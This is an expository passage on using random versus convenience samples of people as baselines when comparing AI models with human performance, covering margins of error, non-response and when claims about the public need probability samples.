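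The objection is reasonable for a research group that only wants to know whether its test is solvable or which of two models is better. A few competent people can answer the first question, and the second doesn't require testing people. The group can report that 500 paid members of an online panel averaged 64%, which costs nothing extra and is true regardless of selection bias.

A random sample also needs fewer people than the size of some convenience samples suggests. If 100 randomly chosen adults all took the reasoning test, the margin of error for their average would be about 3 points, which is small enough to check whether a model that scores 80% is above an average near 64%. Estimating the model's percentile precisely would require more people, because with 100 the margin of error around the 86th percentile is about 7 percentage points. In practice, many of those chosen would decline,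 so researchers would have to invite more people and still calculate bounds or weight the results.

Choosing a smaller target population can make a probability sample cheap. Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether its 200 editors need software to detect AI-generated images. It has a complete list, so it can test a random selection of them during working hours, or test all 200. The newspaper can use the result for its decision even though the result doesn't describe the public.

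The cost objection is weakest when the claim about the public is the reason for the study. A government deciding whether to require labels on AI-generated videos needs to know how often ordinary viewers are fooled, including people who would never join a panel or take an online quiz. A company that sells detection software and announces that "people" can't spot fakes is also making a claim about the public. If it can't afford a sample that supports the claim, it can still publish the result for the people it tested.
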